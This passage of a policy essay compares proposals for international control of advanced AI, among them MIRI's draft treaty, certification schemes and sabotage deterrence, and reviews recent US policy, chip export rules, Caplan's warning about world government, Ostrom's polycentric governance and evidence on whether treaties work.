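Trager and colleagues exclude AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services from their proposal, because they expect military arms control to be slower and more difficult and think that serious risks will appear first in civilian AI. A government could therefore regulate its companies perfectly while its army built far more dangerous AI. Import bans would also be difficult to apply as AI spread through the economy, because customs officers cannot tell by looking at a car whether an uncertified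 model helped to design it.

The two proposals differ most over a state that refuses to join whatever the penalties. Under certification, that state loses trade but can continue developing AI. This may be acceptable for risks such as many forms of misuse, where each additional country that follows the rules makes the world somewhat safer. But if one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, a single hold-out is too dangerous, so Scher and colleagues would go beyond trade restrictions. Their scheme is more likely to restrain the last hold-out, but also more likely to start a war.

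### When algorithms outrun the limits

Fixed limits on computing become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. The 16 chips that anyone may keep without inspection could then do in a week what would now take them two years, and the training run would need no approval.

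Progress can be more abrupt than the average suggests. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven, which is equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

Scher and colleagues reply that this is why they would restrict research as well as chips. The coalition's technical body would also test new models to see what a given amount of training can now produce. Its head could lower the limits immediately for thirty days, but the Council would have to agree to keep them lower after that. Approved training runs could use only techniques on an official list.

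Lowering the limits works only up to a point, because they would eventually cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. So the agreement depends on the research restrictions, which are harder to enforce than the rules on chips. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies, few enough that governments could plausibly track them. But millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and a few of them working on an entirely different approach might need only common hardware.

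The coalition can refuse to sell chips to a hold-out country, but it cannot take back knowledge that the country's scientists already have. Every improvement those scientists make reduces the number of chips they need, which weakens the coalition's main source of leverage. Article XII would allow action against outsiders who do restricted research, but a small group of theorists offers no useful target for an air strike.

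AI itself could also speed up the research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to the creation of superintelligence. They warned that once models could, inspectors would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be far more intrusive. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that judgment needs to be revisited. The objection suggests that limits on computing would delay superintelligence by years rather than decades unless the research restrictions held, including in countries that had never accepted them.

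### A council of two

The more political objection is that nobody has given the United States and China the right to decide for the world. MIRI's *Summary* says the Council would consist of these two countries "initially and perhaps ultimately". In the full draft, an Indian company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present in person. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments. The two countries could also amend the treaty alone. Other members could make recommendations, which the Council would have to consider but could reject.

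The consensus rule adds to the imbalance. An inspection of a suspected site needs the approval of the whole Council, so either founder could block one on its own territory, which no other member could do. Each founder would then have to rely on its spies and satellites to check the other.

Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement mainly on the practical grounds that no agreement can work without both countries and that a small council can react quickly when the technology changes. They leave open who else might join the Council and allow it to invite selected members to its discussions. A country with no prospect of building superintelligence might also prefer two powers that have stopped racing to two that race without consulting anyone.

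*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a more inclusive version with a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat but no veto, and a conference in which every member has one vote would elect the other ten. A majority of the council could order an inspection. The inspecting agency would not share details of a declared training run unless it found a violation.

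This would be fairer to smaller members, but harder for the two indispensable members, the United States and China, to accept, because other countries could vote to inspect a laboratory in either one against its government's wishes. Any single member could also block an amendment to the main text, so a hold-out could again obstruct the treaty. The clauses on non-members are almost identical to those in the two-power draft, so the extra seats would give members more say but would not help a country that has refused to join and may be bombed.

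Trager and colleagues would give seats on their organisation's board to countries without advanced AI industries, and to technical experts and civil society. Such seats are easier to offer when the penalty for disagreement is lost trade. Legitimacy also has practical value for the MIRI proposal, because the coalition needs Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation to control the supply of chips and needs other countries not to shelter its targets. A council of two would be quicker to set up but could create more hold-outs.

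### Getting the founders to start

All of this assumes that the United States and China want the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to stop developing AI. The coalition can start without most countries, but not without these two. Its methods for dealing with outsiders would not work on either of them, since nobody could safely bomb the data centres of a nuclear-armed superpower.

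They therefore sketch a gradual route, which they call hypothetical rather than recommended. The two governments would first declare that they will not use AI to attack power grids, hospitals or other critical infrastructure. They would begin to track chips at home and study verification methods. Next they would set up secure communication lines, tell each other confidentially about their most powerful systems once a year, and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after taking these steps. The treaty would come next, and other countries would then join.

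The early steps require little of the two governments, and each would give them information about each other that they would need for the next step. But a gradual start is hard to reconcile with the rest of the case. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because chips will spread, training will become cheaper and governments may build secret data centres. Every year spent on declarations would make the eventual treaty harder to verify. MIRI hopes that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could shorten the process, and wants a detailed text ready if that happens.

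## The case for national strength and deterrence

Defenders of national strength would not wait for a coalition led by the United States and China, which both governments would have to want, or for a world authority, which nearly every government would have to accept. Their case starts from how much a powerful state would pay to protect its own citizens.

### What Americans would pay for their own safety

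Shulman and Thornley argue from self-interest in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They judge prevention by the cost-benefit test that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade. On these estimates, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

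Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, research on AI safety and steps to make nuclear war less likely. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

To put a value on the lives saved, they use what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their risk of death by one in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. That is the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses. The rest is arithmetic:

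| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Fall in the risk of a global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| Fall in each American's risk of death (at least 5/9 of that) | 0.055 percentage points |
| Lives saved on average, among 330 million Americans | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Share that goes to Americans alive today (80 per cent) | $517 billion |
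| Cost of the package | under $400 billion |

The package passes a cost-benefit test even on deliberately cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

Most of the argument depends on the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, which they illustrate rather than demonstrate. They ask readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On the cautious figures, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points. That is only a thirtieth of the 1.85 per cent risk, so anyone who accepts Ord's estimates will probably think it easy to achieve. For someone who thinks the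 risk is ten times smaller, the same package would have to remove a third of it to break even.

Shulman and Thornley note that they leave out several benefits. They assign no value to preventing disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people, although they cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. On that estimate, lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, enough to pay for all their pandemic measures. They also count only American lives. Cutting the risk of a disaster that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points would save about 5 million lives worldwide on average, but the table includes fewer than 4 per cent of them.

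The public good problem arises again in Shulman and Thornley's example of a measure that would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The United States would gain only $646 billion, so the measure would be too expensive for it to fund alone, but it would be well worth funding for a group of countries that shared the cost.

How much this matters depends on how much safety the expensive measures would add. Shulman and Thornley expect returns to fall steeply, partly because measures overlap. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 per cent. Laboratory safety reforms that halve the first chance would remove half a percentage point. If monitoring has already halved the second chance, the same reforms would remove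 only a quarter of a point. A rich country acting alone might therefore achieve much of the available reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley say cooperation would still make further useful measures affordable, especially on climate change.

Their package also supports international institutions. It would give the Biological Weapons Convention more staff and the power to investigate suspected breaches, help the International Atomic Energy Agency check that states comply with inspection agreements, and bring the treaty banning nuclear tests into force. A government that followed their advice only to protect its own citizens would still pay for international institutions.

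Self-interest has not been enough so far either. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and Shulman and Thornley report that funding to prevent pandemics had not risen much since. They blame the difficulty of imagining such disasters and the weak incentives to campaign for safety. Although they show that the US government has good reason to spend more, they do not show that it will.

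### Staying ahead

Domestic spending does little to stop a foreign laboratory from building a dangerous AI system. One answer is to stay so far ahead in AI development that no foreign laboratory builds such a system first.

A developer that stops for a year to test a risky system will lose its lead halfway through if its nearest rival is six months behind. If the rival is two years behind, the developer can finish the tests and still be a year ahead. A long lead postpones the choice Bostrom feared, between launching too early and losing to someone more reckless. The leader can also decide when to stop without having to trust anyone else's promises.

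A pact restrains only the governments that comply with it. If one government cheated on an AI pact, as the Soviet Union did on the Biological Weapons Convention, the least trustworthy member could overtake the honest ones.

A lead might also improve the terms of a later agreement. In a newspaper column, *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) writes that US policymakers want to extend the American lead over China to as much as two years before they negotiate. He puts the present lead at six to twelve months and China's own production of AI computing power at about 4 per cent of America's, but gives no sources for any of this. The policymakers he describes hope China would accept a deal soon for fear of a more lopsided one later.

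Mahmood himself sees a difficulty, saying that no two states of unequal strength have ever agreed to restrain a critical technology in a way that took away the leader's advantage or held back the other side's development. The major American and Russian arms treaties set equal limits for both sides. His claim concerns agreements between two states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has many members, did hold back the weaker parties, since it let five countries keep nuclear weapons and barred the other members from acquiring them. Still, if Mahmood is right, a longer American lead could make a deal with China harder to reach.

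The bigger weakness is that a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to be more cautious. Shulman and Thornley warn of a "winner's curse" in AI, because the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead. American companies also compete with each other, and a two-year national lead offers little reassurance to a company whose domestic rival is two months behind. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading American companies signed in September 2026, provides for internal controls and outside audits, but Mahmood notes that it is not legally binding.

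The US government could solve the domestic part of this by taking charge of advanced AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider such a national project, which would have to stay ahead of other countries without provoking a war, keep its systems under control and out of terrorists' hands, turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent anyone from using the project to seize power at home. They think a project is unlikely to meet all these requirements, and they rate the risks of war, loss of control and permanent authoritarian rule as high. Barnett and Scher work at MIRI and favour an international halt, so they are not neutral, but advocates of a lead would still need to explain how to meet each requirement.

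### The American position since 2025

The Trump administration has rejected global governance of AI with increasing firmness. More than 60 countries signed a joint statement on AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, but the United States did not. Vice President JD Vance warned there that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Associated Press, 2025). He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to the transcript in The Spectator. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes him as adding that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window".

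In September 2025 the US president's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). According to the UN transcript, South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, said in the same debate that if AI led to humanity's downfall, the reason would probably be a failure to establish common global norms. Kratsios repeated the American position at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

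At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it. He also called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). He evidently accepts that AI can be dangerous but objects to letting an international body deal with the danger.

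### Allies and chips

The American alternative is to work with chosen partners. On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump's speech, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. The US State Department said that "no nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI in general.

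In the text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, the signatories agree that two things need protection: sensitive technologies that hostile actors might steal or misuse, and critical infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and data networks. They resolve to set up working groups, but they accept no inspections or limits on their own AI development, and they do not mention that people might lose control of AI. The declaration is meant to keep AI technology from hostile actors, on the assumption that it is safe with the signatories.

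*US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reported that an American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to join the agreement the following week. The Netherlands would matter most, because ASML is based there. VOA (2026) paraphrased China's foreign ministry as objecting to "closed, exclusive groupings".

In the same week, the US Department of Commerce closed a gap in its controls on chip exports. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips had been able to rent them in other countries' data centres. Suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company from China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule can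 also apply to chips already installed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s.

With 750 H100s, a company could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty in about 16 days. The rule places no limit on American developers. It would slow Chinese developers at the frontier and so lengthen the American lead, but it would not stop anyone from training a capable model.

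The rule shows how much one country can do without a treaty or any other government's consent if everyone depends on its technology. But partners can resent this kind of power. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that it restricts exports to the United Arab Emirates and disrupts Israeli chip designers. Singapore, the Emirates and Israel had just signed the San Francisco Declaration.

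National policy can also change quickly. The same rule formally abolished the worldwide chip controls that the Biden administration had published less than two years earlier and nobody had ever enforced. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a split within the US government over whether to issue the new rule. It also notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export regulations. Other countries planning around American controls have to guess how long those controls will last.

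### Is the United States a hold-out?

The United States was not much of a hold-out in Paris. The statement it declined to sign was a set of general pledges, which the signatories could carry out without American help. There is also no worldwide treaty limiting AI for it to refuse to join.

The United States would be a full hold-out if other countries agreed to limit the most advanced AI and it refused to join, since many of the leading companies are American. Trump and Kratsios have in effect already announced that it would refuse. Axios (2025) concluded that if AI causes disasters, the United States may be outside any global agreement on how to deal with them.

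American officials say that the UN is the wrong place to manage AI, that each country should control its own policy, and that Washington would rather work with like-minded nations, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. Kratsios has offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American technology. He has also dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation", CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* reports.

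The objection to the UN is reasonable, but Trump's rejection of any form of globalist regulation would rule out a better-designed body too. National control makes sense for harms that stay within a country, but the case for it is much less convincing for a system that could kill people everywhere. If Kratsios were right to dismiss existential risk, hold-out states would not matter, because there would be no catastrophe to prevent. That dispute is about the size of the danger, and arguments about institutions will not resolve it.

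Blaming only Washington would also be unfair. The London think tank Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry internationally when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its companies' models and training methods. China supports global governance in public and founded WAICO, which does not conduct inspections. An American signature alone would not produce an enforceable agreement. The two governments have been discussing how to warn each other of serious AI incidents, so rejecting global governance has not meant refusing all cooperation.

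### Deterrence by sabotage

If neither power will accept inspectors, each might still restrain the other by threatening sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Barnett and Scher call a similar situation "Threat of Sabotage".

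The argument for deterrence starts from the fear that very advanced AI could give one country a decisive military advantage. Its rivals would have a strong motive to prevent that, perhaps by disabling its computers. If every government expects this response, none has much to gain from seeking that advantage. The threat alone might then keep AI development slow.

Suppose a bid for dominance costs 20 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. A country sure of success expects a net gain of 80. If its rivals can stop nine in ten such bids, the expected benefit falls to 10, so the country would lose 10 on average by trying.

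The rival must also have good reason to carry out the threat. Suppose a successful bid would do the rival 100 units of harm, and sabotaging it would do the rival 30, mostly because of the danger of retaliation. If sabotage works nine times in ten, the rival should act only if it thinks the bid has at least a one-in-three chance of success. A government that doubts superintelligence is near will not risk sabotage, so a country that knows its rival has these doubts will not be deterred.

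Deterrence appeals to people worried about hold-outs because it doesn't require any state's agreement. It applies equally to a state that rejects a treaty and to one that signs and cheats, provided that others can see what the state is doing. Barnett and Scher consider slower AI development and the limited need for cooperation its main advantages.

They doubt it would be stable. Governments would need a clear view of each other's AI projects and a reliable way to disrupt them. Both probably exist while the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, since large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. Neither would be certain if better methods let a country do the same work with far fewer chips. Security at the laboratories would also have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the technology but weak enough for foreign governments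 to spy on the work and sabotage it.

The other worry is escalation, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack. A government that relies on sabotage has to act before the harm occurs and judge whether a particular training run is a bid for dominance or an ordinary commercial project. Iran had no nuclear weapons to use in response to the air strikes of June 2025, but China and the United States both have them.

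Deterrence is also hard to combine with a national lead. A two-year lead might give American developers time to be careful, but Beijing could see it as the kind of bid for dominance that, under deterrence, China ought to sabotage. If Washington protected the lead by hiding or securing its laboratories, China would know less about their work and might strike on suspicion. If the United States let inspectors in, they could reassure the Chinese government that the Americans were using the time for safety tests.

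## The case against concentrating authority

Deterrence leaves rival powers in place, and some critics of global authority regard that rivalry as a safeguard. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, argues this in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He fears that a state with no rivals could come under a dictatorship that lasts indefinitely, and that people frightened of other catastrophes might build such a state.

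### Why a world tyranny might last

The worst totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and its Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. In a draft chapter he quoted on the blog Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether such regimes have to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

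His answer depends on succession. A totalitarian regime outlives its founders only if the next leaders still believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime must either shut out foreign influence and fall dangerously behind them, or keep up and expose its future leaders to ideas that may destroy their belief in the regime. A world state could shut out dissenting ideas without falling behind anyone. No foreign army could defeat it either, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar point about ordinary misgovernment, which people could no longer escape by moving abroad.

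Three regimes are a small sample, and outsiders overthrew only one of them. Foreign influence may have helped change the other two, but officials who had survived Stalin or Mao also had their own reasons to want fewer purges. A world dictator would also lack a foreign enemy to justify emergency powers, as a commenter on Caplan's Econlib post argued.

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He must therefore put the chance of a single world state at one in five at most, since a quarter of anything larger would exceed 5 per cent. A government could also use genetic screening to breed a docile population. If screening for personality became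 cheap and accurate, his estimate would be 10 per cent under extensive government regulation and 3 per cent if parents kept the choice.

Caplan admits that these are guesses. The difference between 0.1 and 25 per cent also exaggerates the danger of a peaceful federation, because in some of the futures with only one state, a totalitarian power has conquered all the others.

Ord counts such a regime as an existential catastrophe because, if permanent, it would deprive humanity of its better futures no matter how many people survived. Caplan accepts that totalitarianism would probably not cause extinction, since three-quarters of Cambodians survived three years of Khmer Rouge rule. But he suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. His probability estimate covers any such regime that lasts a thousand years, so the chance of a permanent one must be lower.

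A 25 per cent risk spread evenly over ten centuries is a little under 3 per cent per century. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI and engineered pandemics at about 13 per cent this century. If both estimates are right, a world state that prevented a quarter of that danger would be worth its own risk, at least for now. But Caplan does not believe the dangers are that large. He wrote on Econlib (2008) that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause. He also warned that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the rationale for a world government, though he said he had never lost a night's sleep over that possibility either. Much of this disagreement is about how likely the other catastrophes are.

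### How Bostrom and Ord reply

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom concedes that a world government would be a single point of failure, and that a malign group that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He weighs these risks against the benefits, which include fewer wars and arms races.

In *The Precipice*, Ord distinguishes a world whose countries can no longer wage war on each other from a politically uniform world with a single point of control. He thinks the second could increase existential risk by making global totalitarianism possible. He would prefer the fewest binding rules needed to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone, perhaps set out in a kind of constitution for humanity with its own funding and enforcement.

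Caplan's figure of 0.1 per cent may not apply to Ord's proposal, even though it would leave some two hundred countries in existence, because the number of countries is a poor measure of how much power lies at the centre. An authority with its own nuclear arsenal, which Bostrom contemplates, could dominate states that remained formally independent. Even the minimum set of rules that would work may be large. Inspectors could probably control plutonium without watching ordinary citizens, but if anyone could make a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom's argument would require constant surveillance of everyone, in every country. Ord's reply is therefore much more reassuring about dangers like plutonium than about dangers like pathogens.

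### One institution or many

Even an institution that never threatened anyone's freedom might do its job badly. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to examine what AI governance would gain or lose from a single body. They define centralisation as putting the oversight of an issue under one global institution, and fragmentation as a patchwork of institutions with different members, remits and often rules. Most real arrangements fall between the two.

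| | One central institution | Many separate institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Its rules carry weight with states and other bodies | Bodies may compete or contradict one another |
| Cost of taking part | One set of meetings, reports and experts | Poorer states and civil society groups struggle to attend everything |
| Speed | Slow to negotiate and set up | Small, like-minded groups may act sooner |
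| Membership | Strict rules put off major powers | A reluctant power can join some agreements and skip others |
| Brittleness | One failure or capture affects everything | All the bodies would have to fail at once |

The World Trade Organization shows how much power a central body can have. Governments negotiating environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental agreements have no comparable central body. The Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although hydrofluorocarbons are powerful greenhouse gases. No authority stood above both the ozone and climate treaties to resolve the conflict, which persisted until governments amended the protocol at Kigali.

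More powerful institutions usually take longer to negotiate, because more governments have more at stake. The 1947 tariff talks among 19 countries took 8 months, while the round that began in 1986, with 125 countries, took 91 months.

The trade-off that matters most for hold-outs is between breadth and depth, because it is hard for an agreement to have both many members and demanding rules. Cihon and colleagues say negotiators substantially weakened the Paris Agreement so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States left anyway, and the other members kept the weaker terms. WAICO now has many members, but its rules are not very demanding. MIRI's draft treaty is so demanding that neither of the two countries it needs most is ready to sign.

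A central body may also break because it cannot adapt. Companies or governments that want to capture it need to lobby in only one place. It can discredit better proposals by failing publicly, or block them by surviving without achieving anything. But a patchwork of institutions can also be captured, because powerful states and firms can afford to send people to every meeting.

A patchwork also allows "forum shopping", in which a government takes an issue to whichever body suits it. Rich countries moved the dispute over intellectual property from a UN trade and development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners against landmines went outside a deadlocked UN forum and got a treaty. The United States rejects governance of AI through the UN but signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners, choosing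 a forum that requires it to give up very little.

Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation, but that locking in a bad one could be worse. For now, they advise monitoring whether existing bodies conflict, coordinate and fill gaps. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the debate shifted in 2025 from a coherent global system towards fragmented regulation. That describes what governments are doing but doesn't show that the result is safe. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues listed AI that outperforms humans at every task among the problems that international law did not clearly cover. Fragmented regulation can grow for years without anyone filling a gap like that.

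### Ostrom's many centres of decision

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, gave the most developed defence of having many authorities. In a polycentric system, many decision-making centres are formally independent but take account of each other by competing, cooperating or settling disputes through shared procedures. *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (Ostrom, 2010) applies the idea to climate change.

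She starts by disputing the conventional theory of collective action, which predicts that nobody will contribute to a shared benefit unless an outside authority makes them. Researchers studying forests, water and other shared resources have found free riders, but also a surprisingly large number of small and medium-sized groups that cooperate. These groups cooperate most readily when members know who else is involved, can earn a reputation for keeping their word, and trust that most of the others are complying.

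Much of Ostrom's evidence comes from cities. In the 1950s, many scholars thought that American metropolitan areas had far too many separate governments. Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments that served similar neighbourhoods, and never found a large department that gave citizens better direct services than the smaller ones in the same area. In a further study of 80 metropolitan areas, they found that departments rarely duplicated each other's services. Large units still had a place in effective city government, but they were not enough by themselves.

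She argues that waiting for a global treaty is the riskiest course on climate change. Many measures bring local benefits, such as lower heating bills or cleaner air, so households and cities have reasons to act that the simple public good argument leaves out. By 2010 the mayors of 1,026 American cities had pledged to cut emissions. Different places can also try different policies and copy the ones that work.

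Ostrom acknowledges the weaknesses. A factory can move to a country with laxer rules, taking its emissions with it. Some firms appear to have started making a potent greenhouse gas, HFC-23, mainly to earn credits for destroying it, because the credits were worth almost twice as much as the refrigerants they sold. Many governments and companies were free riding. Local efforts had not yet greatly reduced global emissions, and Ostrom called an international treaty a "vital, but missing step".

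Her argument suits climate change partly because each tonne of carbon adds only a little to the harm. If only half the world's cities cut their emissions, they still reduce the warming. By contrast, a single pathogen or AI system could kill everyone. People can learn from near misses and smaller accidents, but not from a mistake that leaves no survivors.

Overlapping authorities can still help. Suppose three independent agencies would each catch nine in ten attempts to build such a pathogen. If all three watch every laboratory, only one attempt in a thousand escapes them all. But if each watches only its own region, the builders will go wherever supervision is weakest. If the agency there catches only half of all attempts, half will succeed, however good the other agencies are. The protection comes from several agencies checking the same laboratories, and it shrinks if they tend to miss the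 same attempts.

A polycentric approach therefore works better for outbreak monitoring, vaccines and laboratory safety, where cities and countries can experiment and most of what they do will help even if others do nothing. It is less suited to the final ban on a technology where no failure is acceptable, because that ban has to cover every place where someone could use the technology. Ostrom's own system has room for such a rule, since she wants larger units to deal with free riders and local tyrants.

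### What 224 studies found about treaties

Whether a global rule would work is partly a factual question. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tried to answer it by applying methods from medical research to treaties of every kind among three or more countries. The work took ten years, Hoffman wrote in an article for Democracy Without Borders. His team searched 11 databases and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties among 24,096 records.

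Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these studies gave enough detail to combine statistically, and that the final analysis covered 53 treaties. Because the studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, the researchers converted the results to Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error to show how clearly it differs from zero. They then compared policy areas and treaty designs.

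Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. In the other five areas (the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security), the researchers found no significant effect in the intended direction. Some treaties may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

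Outside trade and finance, enforcement through consequences such as financial sanctions or expulsion was the only design choice that showed promise. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. Treaties also seemed to do better when fewer countries negotiated them, perhaps because each extra country brings another demand to accommodate. Effects were larger just after signing than after ratification, so the attention and diplomacy around a negotiation may matter more than the resulting law.

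These findings support the case for a small coalition with sanctions more than the case for a universal body that depends on reports and goodwill. But they are awkward for critics of central power too, because the one feature that seems to make treaties work would also make a global authority dangerous.

The evidence is thinner than the paper's title suggests. More than 250,000 treaties exist, and researchers had evaluated very few of them well enough to include in the analysis. Poirier and Hoffman say that many treaties either have not worked or have not been rigorously studied. The finding on enforcement is a correlation. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case their compliance would be wrongly attributed to the penalties.

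### Judging a treaty by what never happened

Treaties against rare catastrophes are especially hard to evaluate, because success means that nothing happens. If a treaty halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the chance of fifty years without one rises from 61 per cent to 78 per cent. Fifty disaster-free years would therefore barely help researchers tell whether a treaty had halved the danger or done nothing. Researchers also have only one world to study, and after an extinction nobody would be left to record the failure.

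Researchers can study intermediate results, such as how many countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963, when four countries had them, President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 might have them by the 1970s. Only five more have them today, although dozens could build them, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* The Non-Proliferation Treaty may deserve much of the credit, but many countries that joined did not want a bomb, and others relied on American protection. Kennedy's forecast may also have been too gloomy, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty.

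Average compliance can also be misleading, because a weapons ban can fail even when almost every member obeys it. If 99 of 100 members comply but the other builds a pathogen that could kill everyone, the treaty has failed at its purpose, even though it would look like a success in a study of average compliance. The Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons under a treaty that banned them.

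## Which risks can one outsider keep alive?

A single violation can defeat a ban on a deadly pathogen, whereas an agreement to cut carbon emissions can survive many, because national efforts combine differently in the two cases. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that the supply of a public good can equal the smallest contribution, as a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, or the largest, as when several people shoot at a target and one hit is enough. Economists had previously assumed that the supply was the sum of all contributions.

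Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods along these lines and adds a chapter on mutual restraint, "agreeing what states ought not to do". In the table, x is the effort each country makes and X is the protection the world gets. For restraint, d is the danger each country creates and D is the danger the world faces.

| How efforts combine | Formula | Example | What one refusal does |
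|---|---|---|---|
| Best single effort | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Deflecting an asteroid | Nothing, if another capable state acts |
| Sum of efforts | X = x₁ + … + xₙ | Cutting emissions | Removes that state's share |
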